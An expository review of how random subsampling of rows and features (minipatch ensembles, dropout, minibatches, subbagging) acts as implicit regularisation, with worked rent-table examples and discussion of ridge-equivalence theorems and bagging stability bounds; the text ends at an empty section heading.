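# Random subsampling of training data and features as implicit regularisation

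## What is sampled and how sensitivity is measured

Random subsampling means training a model on a random part of the data at a time instead of on all of it at once. A random forest averages many decision trees, typically fitting each tree to a random sample of the rows and considering only a few random columns at each split. Neural networks learn from small random batches of examples, and many also train with some inputs or internal units switched off at random. People subsample partly to save time and memory, but models trained this way often also do better on new data. A common explanation is that the sampling acts as regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from following its training data too closely. Programmers usually add regularisation on purpose, as a penalty in the formula that training minimises. Regularisation is implicit when the training procedure produces a similar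 effect without such a penalty.

Researchers disagree about how this works. Some hold that subsampling behaves like a ridge penalty (explained below). Others stress that averaging over subsamples limits the effect of any one data point or feature, or that the noise of small batches steers training towards solutions that suit many examples at once. More sceptical researchers hold that sampling only moves influence from some points to others. These accounts concern different procedures and often different measures of sensitivity, so we illustrate both with a case small enough to work by hand.

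### Three procedures on one table

Suppose a letting agent has recorded four features and the rent for each of six flats, with every value given as a difference from a typical flat in some convenient unit.

| Flat | Size | Age | Distance | Floor | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| E | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
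| F | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

There are n = 6 training points and d = 4 features, so their ratio is γ = d/n = 2/3. A linear model predicts the rent as a weighted sum of the features. The weights are its coefficients, and ordinary least squares sets them to minimise the sum of squared errors.

A minipatch is a small random submatrix of such a table. Yao, Wang and Allen (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Graph Learning for Huge Data via Minipatch Ensembles*, trace the idea to random forests, stochastic optimisation and dropout. Yao, LeJeune and colleagues (2021), in *Minipatch Learning as Implicit Ridge-Like Regularization*, build a minipatch ensemble by drawing some rows and some columns, fitting an unpenalised model to them and setting the coefficients of the missing columns to zero. They repeat this B times and average the coefficients. If each draw keeps four of the six flats and two of the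 four features, the instance ratio is p = 2/3 and the feature ratio is q = 1/2. A draw of A, C, D and F with size and distance gives coefficients of 2 for size and −1 for distance. A draw of B, C, D and E with size and floor gives 3 for size and 1 for floor. With B = 2 the ensemble has 2.5 for size, −0.5 for distance, 0.5 for floor and nothing for age. The zeros halve the coefficients of distance and floor, because each feature was absent from one of the two fits. Over many draws, size would be absent from about half of the fits too. In practice B is much larger, and Yao, LeJeune and colleagues found 1,000 enough for most problems. Selection is normally uniform, so every row is equally likely to be drawn, and so is every column, whatever values they contain. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, state this as a formal assumption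 of their theory.

Dropout trains a single model and hides parts of it during training. In the rent example, all four coefficients start at zero and the step size is 0.1. The first update uses flat A, and coin flips with q = 1/2 keep size and distance and hide the other two features. The model predicts 0 where the rent is 3, and each visible coefficient moves by 0.1 × 3 × the feature's value, so the size coefficient rises to 0.6 and the distance coefficient to 0.3. The second update uses flat C, with size and floor visible. The size coefficient carries over, so the model now predicts 0.6. The error is 3.4, and the update raises the size coefficient to 0.94 and the floor coefficient to 0.34. After training, the model uses every feature, and the coefficients are multiplied by q to make up for the larger number of active inputs. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced the method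 in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, mainly for hidden units, the nodes between a neural network's input and output. They omitted each hidden unit with probability one half for each training case, and halved the units' outgoing weights at test time.

Minibatch gradient descent uses every feature but computes each update from b examples instead of all n. With b = 2, a batch might contain B and E. If the coefficients start at zero, the errors are 2 and −4, and averaging the two corrections changes the coefficient on size by 0.3, age by 0.1, distance by 0.2 and floor by 0.1. A batch of A and D would have lowered the age and floor coefficients instead of raising them, and this disagreement between batches is the noise that sampling introduces. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) describes two popular ways of choosing the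 examples, fresh uniform draws at every step or repeated passes through a shuffled list, and its results cover both.

The minipatch ensemble trains B models independently and averages them at the end. Dropout and minibatches affect a single training run, in which each update starts from where the last one stopped. Bagging averages models trained on random samples of the data drawn with replacement (subbagging draws without replacement). Dropout resembles bagging only loosely, although Hinton and colleagues described it as "an extreme form of bagging". Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, point out that dropout's sub-networks share their parameters, that most of them never receive a gradient step, and that the final averaging is only a fast approximation.

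They also tested whether sharing parameters matters. They trained 360 separate networks on resampled handwritten digits, each with one random mask fixed throughout, and averaged them. The ensemble misclassified 1.66% of the test digits, against 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, because they had tuned the settings for it and 360 is a tiny fraction of the possible masks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that sharing parameters does some of the regularising. *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017) similarly concludes that dropout amounts to ensemble learning except that the set of hidden units changes at every iteration, and that the changing set does better. So a theorem about averages of independent models does not automatically apply to dropout, and still less to minibatches.

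### Overfitting and the ridge penalty

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that do not recur in new data. With six independent features for the six flats, least squares could reproduce every rent exactly, including whatever was accidental in it. Hinton and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks. When a network has enough hidden units and little data, many different settings of the weights fit the training set almost perfectly. These settings give different predictions on new cases, and nearly all of them do worse there than on the training set. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

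Ridge regression is the standard explicit remedy for linear models. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where X is the table of features, y the column of rents and λ ≥ 0 the strength of the penalty. The solution is β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix. If size is the only feature, the formula reduces to a fraction. The squared sizes add up to 12 and the products of size and rent to 26, so least squares gives 26/12 = 2.17, and a penalty of λ = 12 gives 26/24 = 1.08, half as much.

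### Instance and feature instability

One way to measure sensitivity is to delete something, retrain, and see how far a prediction moves. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, define two quantities of this kind:

instance instability = (1/n) Σᵢ E[(f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x))²]

feature instability = (1/d) Σⱼ E[(f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x))²]

Here f is the model trained on the whole table, and x is the point at which it predicts. The model f₋ᵢ is retrained without row i, and f₋ⱼ without column j. The expectation E is taken over the random choices made in training. Some results also average over the data set and the test point, which makes them weaker because they then apply to typical tables rather than to every table. Deleting a row also removes its rent, whereas deleting a column leaves all the rents in place. Ma and Sun delete features instead of replacing them because replacement would require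 an extra rule for generating substitute values.

The least-squares fit on size alone predicts 2.17 for a new flat with size 1. Removing A changes this prediction by 0.33, removing C or E by 0.17, removing F by 0.08, and removing B or D by less than 0.02. The instance instability, which is the mean of the squared changes, is 0.029. This corresponds to a typical change of about 0.17, half the largest change.

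In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) turn this difference into two definitions, both of which use a tolerance ε and a probability δ. An algorithm is stable on average if, for every data set and every test point, removing a randomly chosen training point changes the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. It is stable in the worst case if the same bound holds whichever training point is removed. An algorithm can therefore be stable on average even if a few points have a large effect on its predictions. Hardt and colleagues use a worst-case notion called uniform stability, which is the largest expected difference in loss on any example, including the training examples, between training on any two data sets that differ in one example. Because this notion is strict, they can use it to bound the expected generalisation gap directly.

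The distinction matters even for ordinary ridge regression. With λ = 12, the instance instability in the example falls from 0.029 to 0.013, and the largest single change falls from 0.33 to 0.18. But the change in the prediction from removing flat F rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

### Shared and redrawn seeds

All three procedures involve chance, so two runs on the same table can give different models. With an ensemble of one model, drawing A, C, D and F gave a size coefficient of 2, and drawing B, C, D and E gave 3. For a flat with size 1 that is otherwise typical, the two predictions differ by one unit, even though no flat was removed from the table. This difference is three times the largest effect of deleting a flat from the least-squares fit.

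If flat B is deleted and both runs use the draw of A, C, D and F, the prediction does not change. If the second run makes a new draw, the change in the prediction reflects both the deletion of B and the randomness of the draw. Soloff and colleagues, and Ma and Sun in their basic definitions, therefore give both runs the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice. In their analysis of linear regression, however, Ma and Sun redraw the rows after deleting a row, or the columns after deleting a column, and keep the other draws unchanged. Under that convention, one part of the instability does not shrink as n grows and falls only in inverse proportion to the number of models. A figure measured under one convention is therefore a poor guide to the figure under the other, especially for small ensembles. With very many models, the randomness averages out and the choice of convention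 hardly matters.

Sensitivity is harder to measure in neural networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with identical starting weights, batches and other training noise, then slightly disturbed one copy. Early in training, changing as little as a single weight reliably sent the two copies towards different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. They perturbed weights rather than data, but leaving out an example also begins as a small change in the weights, at the first update that would have used it. If that update comes early, a shared seed may not isolate the example's contribution.

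The alternative is to compare many runs with many runs, which requires training many models. Estimating the effect of removing one point to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, and n/σ² for a whole training set of n points, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). *f-INE* (2025) notes that influence scores change from one training run to the next, so removing supposedly influential examples may not have the predicted effect, and proposes a definition that compares distributions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also compares distributions. In its small regression example, removing one of the points barely moved the mean prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs, a change that an average over runs can miss.

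### Three things "regularises" can mean

The claim that subsampling regularises may mean that it shrinks coefficients, narrows the generalisation gap, or makes the model change less when a training point or feature is removed. These effects often occur together, but not always.

Coefficient size alone is a poor guide to sensitivity. Recording floor area in square centimetres instead of square metres makes its least-squares coefficient ten thousand times smaller but changes no predictions. Even with the units fixed, shrinkage can make a model more sensitive. Suppose the agent's only features are two identical columns for size. Many least-squares solutions then fit equally well, and the smallest, which is the usual choice, gives each column a coefficient of 1.08. Deleting either column and retraining gives the other a coefficient of 2.17, so predictions don't change and the feature instability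 is zero. With a ridge penalty of λ = 12, each column gets 0.72, for a total of 1.44. After one is deleted, the other gets only 1.08, because the penalty for the same total weight is smaller when two columns share it. The prediction at size 1 therefore drops by 0.36. The penalty makes the model more sensitive to losing a feature, raising the feature instability from zero to 0.13, but less sensitive to losing a flat, lowering the instance instability from 0.029 to 0.012.

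A learner can also be stable at new points and still have a large generalisation gap. One example is a learner that stores the table, returns the recorded rent for any flat in it, and predicts 0 for every other flat. Removing one flat from the table does not change the prediction for a new flat, so the instance instability there is zero. The training error is also zero, but the error on new flats is as large as if the learner had seen no data. Soloff and colleagues use a memorising learner of this sort to show that average stability at a fixed test point does not rule out overfitting to the training points. The prediction changes only when the test point is the deleted flat, so a worst-case definition that covers the training points would detect this sensitivity.

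The relationship is looser in less contrived models. Ma and Sun trained random forests on synthetic data with 500 points and 10 features, varying the sampling ratios and tree depth, then used linear regression to predict the generalisation gap from the two instabilities. When a few features carried a strong nonlinear signal, instance instability alone explained 14% of the variation in the gap, feature instability alone 12%, and both together 35%. When a weak signal was spread over many features, the two together explained 68%, most of it due to feature instability. The instabilities are associated with the gap, but they leave roughly one to two thirds of its variation unexplained, so a measured drop in instability is poor evidence about the gap by itself.

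In everyday use, feature instability is also ambiguous, because "removing a feature" may mean retraining without it or blanking it in a trained model. In the example with the duplicated size column, retraining least squares without one copy leaves the prediction at 2.17, but blanking that copy at prediction time cuts it to 1.08 because the other coefficient is not refitted. Dropout blanks inputs throughout training, so it seems more likely to make a model robust to blanking than to retraining without a feature. Ma and Sun's quantity always involves retraining, so zeroing a column in a trained network does not estimate it.

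## The view that random subsampling acts like a ridge penalty

On this view, averaging models trained on random parts of a table does roughly what a ridge penalty does, even if none of the models has a penalty. The sampling ratio takes the place of λ, and keeping less in each draw corresponds to a stronger penalty. LeJeune and colleagues made the strongest case for it. They analysed the minipatch ensemble with ordinary least squares as the base method and proved that, with enough members and the right feature ratio, it predicts new data as well as the best ridge regression on the whole table.

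### Least squares on random submatrices

In their model, the d features of each training point are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The response is the sum of the features weighted by the true coefficients β, plus noise of variance σ². The squares of the true coefficients add to 1. The risk is the expected squared error in predicting the noise-free response of a new point, so a model that always predicts 0 has a risk of 1. Because the features are independent and have unit variance, the risk also equals ‖β̂ − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

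Each of the B minipatches contains pn points and qd features. LeJeune and colleagues assume that every fit has more points than features, so p must be larger than qγ. They let n and d grow with γ fixed. The resulting formulas are exact only in the limit, but 200 rows were enough for them to match the simulations well.

The zeros for missing features shrink the coefficients, as in the rent example, so that each one averages q times its true value over many data sets and draws. The risk also depends on how the errors of different members combine.

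### Errors that two members share

The squared error of an average splits into B² products, one for each ordered pair of members i and j:

‖β̂ − β‖² = (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (β̂ᵢ − β)ᵀ(β̂ⱼ − β)

Of these B² products, B pair a member with itself and measure the size of its error. The other B(B − 1) pair different members and measure how far their errors point the same way. With ten members, 90 of the 100 products are mixed pairs, and with 1,000 members 99.9% are. The risk of a large ensemble therefore comes almost entirely from the error that two different members share.

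Members have errors in common for two reasons. Both may lack the same feature, which happens for a share (1 − q)² of the features. Or both may include the same feature, which happens for a share q², and then estimate its coefficient from the same noisy responses. In expectation, a mixed pair contributes (1 − q)²/(1 − q²γ) because of missing features and σ²q²γ/(1 − q²γ) because of noise. The quantity q²γ is the number of shared features divided by n. As it approaches 1, least squares has almost enough freedom to reproduce the noise, and the small denominator inflates both terms. Their sum is the large-ensemble risk:

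R(q) = ((1 − q)² + σ²q²γ)/(1 − q²γ)

A member's own error is (p(1 − q) + σ²qγ)/(p − qγ). It has a weight of only 1/B, so the risk of an ensemble of B members is

R_B = (1 − 1/B) R(q) + (1/B) (p(1 − q) + σ²qγ)/(p − qγ).

The instance ratio p appears only in the second term. If two members have the same columns but different rows, each has the coefficients it would have had with all n rows, plus a deviation that depends on its own draw. The two draws are independent, so on average the deviations add nothing to the product of the two errors. They do add to each member's own error, but this matters less as B grows. So p affects how many members the ensemble needs but not the risk it converges to. In one simulation, LeJeune and colleagues gave each fit only 10% more points than features. The risk converged nearly ten times more slowly than when every fit used all the points, but it still reached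 the best ridge risk.

### A worked example

Suppose there are twice as many points as features (γ = 0.5), the noise is as strong as the signal (σ² = 1), and every fit keeps all the points (p = 1).

| Feature ratio q | Risk of one member | Risk of ten members | Risk of a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.706 | 0.673 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| 0.586 | 1.0 | 0.473 | 0.414 |
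| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is ordinary least squares, which here does no better than always predicting 0. A single subsampled member does no better either, because the harm from its missing features exactly cancels the benefit of estimating fewer coefficients from noisy data. The exact tie is a coincidence of these values of γ and σ². If each fit kept only 80% of the points, a single member at q = 0.586 would have a risk of 1.23. So the gain comes from averaging, and averaging ten members gives about nine tenths of it.

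The best q solves γq² − (γ(1 + σ²) + 1)q + 1 = 0. The solution is q = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, where the risk is 1 − q ≈ 0.414. Ridge regression with its best penalty, λ = σ²d, has the same risk.

At q = 0.586, the missing features account for 0.586 of a single member's risk and the noise for 0.414. In a very large ensemble, each part is 0.207. LeJeune and colleagues point out that averaging therefore reduces bias as well as variance, although textbooks say it reduces only variance. The difference is partly one of definition, because their bias term includes random variation in which features each member lacks, and the effect of this variation averages out across the ensemble.

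Their formula for rescaled ensembles gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from uniform shrinkage. Halving every coefficient of ordinary least squares, without any sampling, lowers the risk from 1.0 to 0.5. Lowering it further to 0.414 requires shrinking the poorly determined combinations of features more than the others, as ridge does. Rescaling also offsets much of the increase in risk from a badly chosen ratio. With q = 0.293, half the best value, a large ensemble has a risk of 0.567, and multiplying its coefficients by 1.91 reduces this to 0.439.

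The theorem that equates the two risks also assumes that the true coefficients are independent normal draws. Ridge then has the lowest risk of any linear predictor, so no choice of sampling ratios could beat it. Although the theorem compares only risks, under its assumptions the extra risk of any other linear predictor equals the mean squared distance between its coefficients and the ridge coefficients. A large ensemble at the best q must therefore have coefficients close to those of ridge, but the theorem does not imply this for other values of q.

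A ratio that works well for a very large ensemble can work badly for a small one. If there are twice as many features as points and hardly any noise, the best q for a very large ensemble is close to 0.5. Each fit then has almost as many features as points, and its own risk is enormous. In simulations with 200 points and 400 features, LeJeune and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing q for the actual number of members, which generally meant a smaller q.

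### Fits with fewer points than features

When p is smaller than qγ, a fit has more features than points. Infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce its training data exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest norm. The argument that removed p from the risk no longer works, because these coefficients must be a combination of the points drawn. Leaving out points now restricts the model much as leaving out features did before. LeJeune and colleagues calculated that the noise part of the large-ensemble risk becomes σ²p²/(γ − p²), which depends on p but not on q.

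Patil, Du and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Bagging in overparameterized learning*, derived the whole risk for subbagging, where every fit keeps all the features. For independent features with equal variance, the risk is the same curve R(q) with p/γ in place of q. In the worked example, the minimum is therefore at p/γ = 0.586, or p = 0.293. Averaging fits on 29% of the points and all the features gives the same risk, 0.414, as averaging fits on all the points and 59% of the features. In both cases, the smaller dimension of each submatrix is 0.293n.

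Patil and colleagues proved that the best subbagging risk equals the best ridge risk when the features are independent with equal variance. Their risk formulas also cover correlated and non-normal features, but require the response to be linear in the features. They also proved that, when the data contain both signal and noise, the best subsample for a very large ensemble has fewer points than features, even if the full table has many more points than features. The individual fits are poor. In the example, a single fit on 29% of the points has a risk of 1.83, nearly twice that of always predicting 0. Averaging ten such fits lowers the risk to 0.556, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.428.

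Averaging helps most when the full data set has about as many points as features. At that point, an unpenalised model has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, and its error peaks before falling again as features are added, a pattern known as double descent. Ruben and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles*, showed that sampling features moves the peak to the sample size that equals the number of sampled features. They proposed giving the ensemble members different numbers of features, so that their errors do not all peak at the same sample size.

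Their formulas cover correlated features, which LeJeune and colleagues had left open, and in simulations with 2,000 features the predictions matched the measured errors. But they derived the formulas with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and did not show that a feature-sampled ensemble equals the best ridge regression. LeJeune and colleagues suspected that the two differ when features are correlated or have different variances, and that equality would require unequal sampling probabilities. The proof of equality for feature sampling therefore still covers only independent features.

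*Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) surveys results of this kind for linear predictors and notes that none beats optimally tuned ridge. On this view, subsampling can replace a penalty, which is useful when the full table is too large to fit at once, but it is not expected to predict better than a well-chosen penalty.

### The minipatch experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the idea in settings where no theorem applied. They generated features in which the correlation between two columns was 0.6 to the power of the distance between them. One set of experiments had 2,000 examples and 100 features, and the other had 10,000 and 500. They used 60% of the examples for training. Besides least squares, they tried two classification losses, logistic loss and the hinge loss used in support vector machines. They also tried Huber loss, which is for regression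 with outliers because it grows more slowly than the square for large errors. In the Huber experiments, half of the examples had noise with a variance of 100 instead of 1.

For each loss, the experiments compared the average of unpenalised fits on random minipatches with a single ridge-penalised fit on all the training data, tuning q and λ separately. The table gives the gap in test risk and the largest gap in any coefficient, with the smaller experiment first.

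| Loss | Gap in test risk | Largest gap in a coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00006 / 0.00006 | 0.005 / 0.003 |
| Logistic | 0.0005 / 0.0005 | 0.009 / 0.008 |
| Huber | 0.054 / 0.059 | 0.047 / 0.023 |
| Hinge | 0.047 / 0.051 | 0.130 / 0.084 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform nearly the same for all four losses. That seems right for least squares and logistic loss, but the test-risk gaps for Huber and hinge loss are roughly a hundred or more times the gap for logistic loss. Some of the Huber gap may only reflect the larger errors in data with many outliers. The gap in the hinge coefficients is harder to dismiss. The true coefficients in the smaller experiment have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a gap of 0.13 is larger than a typical coefficient.

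Smaller values of q went with larger λ, and for least squares and Huber loss the coefficients followed nearly the same curves as q or λ varied. This suggests that each q has a corresponding λ, which is a stronger result than a match at the best setting alone. The instance ratio made little difference as long as each fit had plenty of examples, as the theory for least squares predicts.

These experiments had twelve training examples for every feature, though, so regularisation could help only a little. With independent features and the same noise, the formula for R(q) gives a risk of 0.091 for unpenalised least squares and 0.083 for the best ensemble. Any sensible method would have come close to the best ridge risk. The least-squares gap of 0.00006 is small even compared with the 0.008 difference between those two risks, so the match is still informative, but experiments with γ close to 1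 would have been a harder test.

Yao and colleagues also used gene-expression data from a study of Alzheimer's disease, predicting a cognition score with least squares and the clinician's diagnosis with hinge loss. In both cases the test-risk curves nearly matched, especially around the best settings. This is encouraging because real gene-expression data need not satisfy any of the theory's assumptions, but it is one data set. They left to later work the question of why the match extends beyond least squares. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, proved that the analogy with ridge fails when each fit picks its features greedily, as the trees in a random forest do.

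### Equivalence paths

The minipatch experiments matched each q to some λ, and a similar match has been proved for subsampling rows. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, studied ensembles in which each member uses all the features and a share p of the points, and may have its own ridge penalty. They proved that many combinations of p and penalty are equivalent in the limit. If subsample size, which is set by p, is plotted against penalty on suitable axes, the equivalent combinations lie on straight lines. A line runs from an ensemble of unpenalised fits on small subsamples to a single ridge fit on the full data.

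The simplest formula for these lines comes from a later paper, Du and Patil (2024), in *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations*. If λ_sub is the penalty in each subsampled fit and λ_full the equivalent penalty on the full data, then

(1 − df/n)(1 − λ_sub/λ_full) = 1 − p.

Here df is the effective degrees of freedom of the full ridge fit, the trace of XᵀX(XᵀX + λ_full I)⁻¹. It measures how many coefficients the model can effectively set freely. Without a penalty it equals the number of features (if there are enough data points), and it falls towards zero as the penalty grows. In the rent example with size as the only feature, a penalty of 12 gives 12/(12 + 12) = 0.5 degrees of freedom.

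When λ_sub = 0, the formula reduces to df = pn, so unpenalised fits on 100 points correspond to a ridge fit with 100 degrees of freedom. The best ridge fit in the worked example has 0.293n degrees of freedom, which is why subbagging worked best at p = 0.293. Members fitted to larger subsamples need some penalty of their own. If each keeps half of the points, λ_sub has to be 29% of λ_full.

Patil and Du needed much weaker assumptions than earlier work. The features must be linear mixtures of independent variables without very heavy tails, and their covariance matrix must not be close to singular. The response can depend on the features in any way, as long as its tails are not too heavy either. As before, n and d grow in proportion.

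They proved two kinds of equivalence. For an ensemble of any size, even a single member, any fixed weighted sum of the coefficients is the same along a path in the limit, provided the length of the weight vector stays bounded. This includes each individual coefficient. Risks are equal only for an ensemble of all possible subsamples, and with B members they can differ by an amount proportional to 1/B. The equality of risks covers the error in the coefficients, the training error, and the error on new data, even if the new data come from a different distribution.

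A single member can match ridge in every coefficient and still predict much worse. In the worked example, a lone fit on 29% of the points has a risk of 1.83 against ridge's 0.414, and the mean squared distance between their coefficient vectors is the difference, 1.41. With d = 10,000 features, the typical gap is 0.012 per coefficient. The gap vanishes as d grows, but so do the coefficients, which have a typical size of 0.01 here. Equality of individual coefficients is therefore a weak result for small ensembles when many features each matter a little. Patil and Du remark that predictions at any test point agree as well, but this can hold only for points whose length stays bounded. The length of a typical new point grows with the square root of d, and a small ensemble's prediction at such a point can be far from ridge's.

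These theorems also do not prove that an ensemble reacts to a deleted training point as ridge regression does. The penalty view makes this plausible, including the uneven effects in the rent example, where a penalty made the prediction more sensitive to one flat. But the effect of deleting one point typically shrinks as n grows, and the theorems show only that the difference between the ensemble and its ridge counterpart also shrinks, at a rate they do not specify. Two models can therefore be equivalent in this sense and still have different instance instabilities.

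One can estimate the path from the data by matching a quantity computed from the subsampled tables to one computed from the full table. Patil and Du did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with ensembles of 100. Errors and weighted sums of coefficients varied little along each path and differed clearly between paths. They also used the equivalence to settle an open question about ridge regression, proving that under mild conditions more data never increases its limiting risk when the penalty is optimally tuned. *Central limit theorems for high-dimensional ridge regression under uniform subsampling* (2026) shows that weighted sums of the coefficients from a ridge fit on subsampled rows are approximately normally distributed around a value shifted by the penalty, which could lead to confidence intervals.

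### Fixed neural features

Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, but people often use a trained network as a fixed feature extractor, recording the activity of a late layer for each image and fitting a linear model to the recorded values. Du and Patil extended the equivalence paths to this case. Their main assumption is asymptotic freeness, a notion from random matrix theory, which roughly means that the choice of which rows to keep must not line up with the main directions of variation in the feature matrix. Uniform sampling makes this plausible because it ignores the values in the matrix.

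Under this assumption, they proved that fixed weighted sums of the coefficients agree along the path, and that risks differ by a term that shrinks as 1/B, as in the linear case. Freeness is hard to check directly for a real network, but they showed that the equivalence holds for two simplified models of such networks. The first is a network with a single random hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. The second is a broad class of kernel methods that includes an idealisation of very wide networks. Patil and Du had conjectured both results from simulations.

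The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Du and Patil took features from ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and computed the degrees of freedom of ridge fits to subsamples of a flower photograph data set. The combinations of subsample size and penalty with equal degrees of freedom lay where the formula predicted, and other networks and data sets gave similar results. Du and Patil also used the theory to choose the subsample size. Ensembles with enough members came close to the best risk when each member was trained on 1% of the data.

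These results concern ridge regression on features that stay the same in every draw. If the network were trained on each subsample, its features would change with the draw, and the ensemble members would no longer be fitted to parts of the same table of features. Du and Patil say the main limitation of their work is that it covers only ridge regression. They suggest that combining their results with those on early stopping might eventually describe minibatch training, which involves both subsampling and gradual optimisation.

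## The view that averaging over subsamples limits the effect of any one point or feature

The penalty view matches ensembles to ridge regression, and most of its proofs need linear models. Another view starts from the averaging. If each member of an ensemble is trained on only part of the data, some members are trained without a given point, so deleting that point can change only the other members' contribution to the average. This reasoning applies to any kind of model, so it leads to stability guarantees for decision trees and neural networks as well as for least squares. The guarantees cover only stability, and a very stable ensemble can still predict badly.

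### Early results

*Bagging Regularizes* (Poggio, Rifkin and colleagues, 2002) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose someone splits 1,000 training points into 20 separate groups of 50, trains one model on each group and averages their predictions. Changing one point affects only one model, so the average moves by a twentieth of that model's change. If the groups stay at 50 points while the total number of points, n, grows, the largest possible change in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ridge-type penalties achieve the same rate.

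The drawback is that no model learns from more than 50 points. Poggio and colleagues expected models trained on larger groups to fit the data better but be less stable. They also noted that averaging does not improve the rate if the learner is already stable. They could not prove a bound tight enough for their purposes for groups drawn at random, which can overlap.

Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, extended the definitions of stability to learners that make random choices. They compared runs with the same random draw, so deleting a point only left a gap in the samples that had contained it. In subbagging, each member has seen the deleted point with probability p, and they showed that the expected change in the average is therefore at most p times the expected change in a single member.

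Averaging over subsamples does not guarantee that the ensemble is more stable than one model trained on everything. A member trained on half of the data usually reacts more strongly to each of its points, which can cancel the benefit of the factor p, the fraction of the data each member uses. The result also helps little with a very unstable learner. Soloff and colleagues point out that reducing the effect of one point to the order of 1/√n would then require p to be of that order too, so with 10,000 points each member could use only about 100.

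### The stability theorem

Soloff and colleagues proved a bound that needs no assumption about the learner except that its predictions lie in a fixed range, here from −M to M. Selection has to be uniform, and the ensemble has to be large enough to average over all possible samples. Then

instance instability ≤ M²/(n − 1) · p/(1 − p).

This holds for every data set and test point, even if the data are not independent or the test point comes from a different distribution.

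With n = 1,000, M = 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, the square root of the bound limits the typical change in a prediction to about 0.032 at p = 0.5 and 0.011 at p = 0.1. In ordinary bagging, which draws n points with replacement, each sample contains about 63% of the distinct points, and the limit is 0.041. With 10,000 points, the typical change stays below 0.1 even when each sample leaves out only 100 of them.

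The proof is shortest when each point enters a sample independently with probability p. Let g be a member's prediction, which depends on the sample, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the sample contains point i and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's prediction f(x) is the mean of g over all samples. If point i is removed from the training data, the prediction becomes f₋ᵢ(x), the mean of g over the samples that do not contain i.

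Let D be the difference between the mean of g over samples with point i and the mean over samples without it. Since a share p of the samples contain the point, f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = pD. The covariance between g and Iᵢ is p(1 − p)D. Therefore

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = Cov(g, Iᵢ)/(1 − p).

So a point has a large effect on the ensemble only if the members' predictions depend strongly on whether they saw it. They cannot depend strongly on many points at once. Each Iᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and the share of the variance of g that it explains is Cov(g, Iᵢ)²/(p(1 − p)Var(g)). Because the Iᵢ are independent, these shares add up, and their total cannot exceed 1. This means that

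Σᵢ Cov(g, Iᵢ)² ≤ p(1 − p) Var(g).

Dividing both sides by n(1 − p)² turns the left side into the instance instability and the right side into Var(g)/n · p/(1 − p). A quantity between −M and M has variance at most M², which gives the theorem with n in place of n − 1. When every sample has exactly pn points, including one point makes the others slightly less likely to appear, and correcting for this changes n to n − 1.

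We can illustrate the bound with the rent table by fitting least squares, with size as the only feature, to each of the 20 possible sets of three flats and averaging the fits. For a flat of size 1, the 20 predictions range from 1.67 to 3.33, with a mean of 2.28 and a variance of 0.206. The ten sets without flat A have a mean of 2.60, so deleting A moves the ensemble's prediction by 0.32. Over all six flats, the instance instability is 0.036, close to the 0.041 given by the variance form of the bound. The form with M gives 3.2 when M = 4, the largest rent in the table, which is too loose to be useful here.

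Least squares on all six flats had an instability of only 0.029, so averaging over half-tables made the model slightly less stable here. The theorem guarantees a certain level of stability, and averaging may not improve the stability of a learner that already reaches it.

For learners in general, though, the bound can't be improved by much. Soloff and colleagues constructed a learner that nearly reaches it. Suppose 20% of the training points carry a mark, and the learner predicts 1 if more than 20% of its sample is marked and 0 otherwise. Deleting any marked point makes a sample slightly less likely to cross the threshold, which lowers the average prediction. In the version of the theorem with a tolerance ε and a probability δ, the guarantee and this counterexample differ by a factor of about three in δε². The theorem also limits only the average effect of deleting a point, and one unusual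 point can still change the prediction by as much as 2pM.

Testing a learner for stability is rarely a practical alternative to averaging. Soloff and colleagues cite a result by Kim and Barber on tests that treat the learner as a black box and assume nothing about the data. If such a test has only as much data as one training set and wrongly certifies an unstable learner at most 5% of the time, then for δ = 0.05 it correctly certifies a stable learner at most 5.3% of the time.

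### Simulations with logistic regression and other learners

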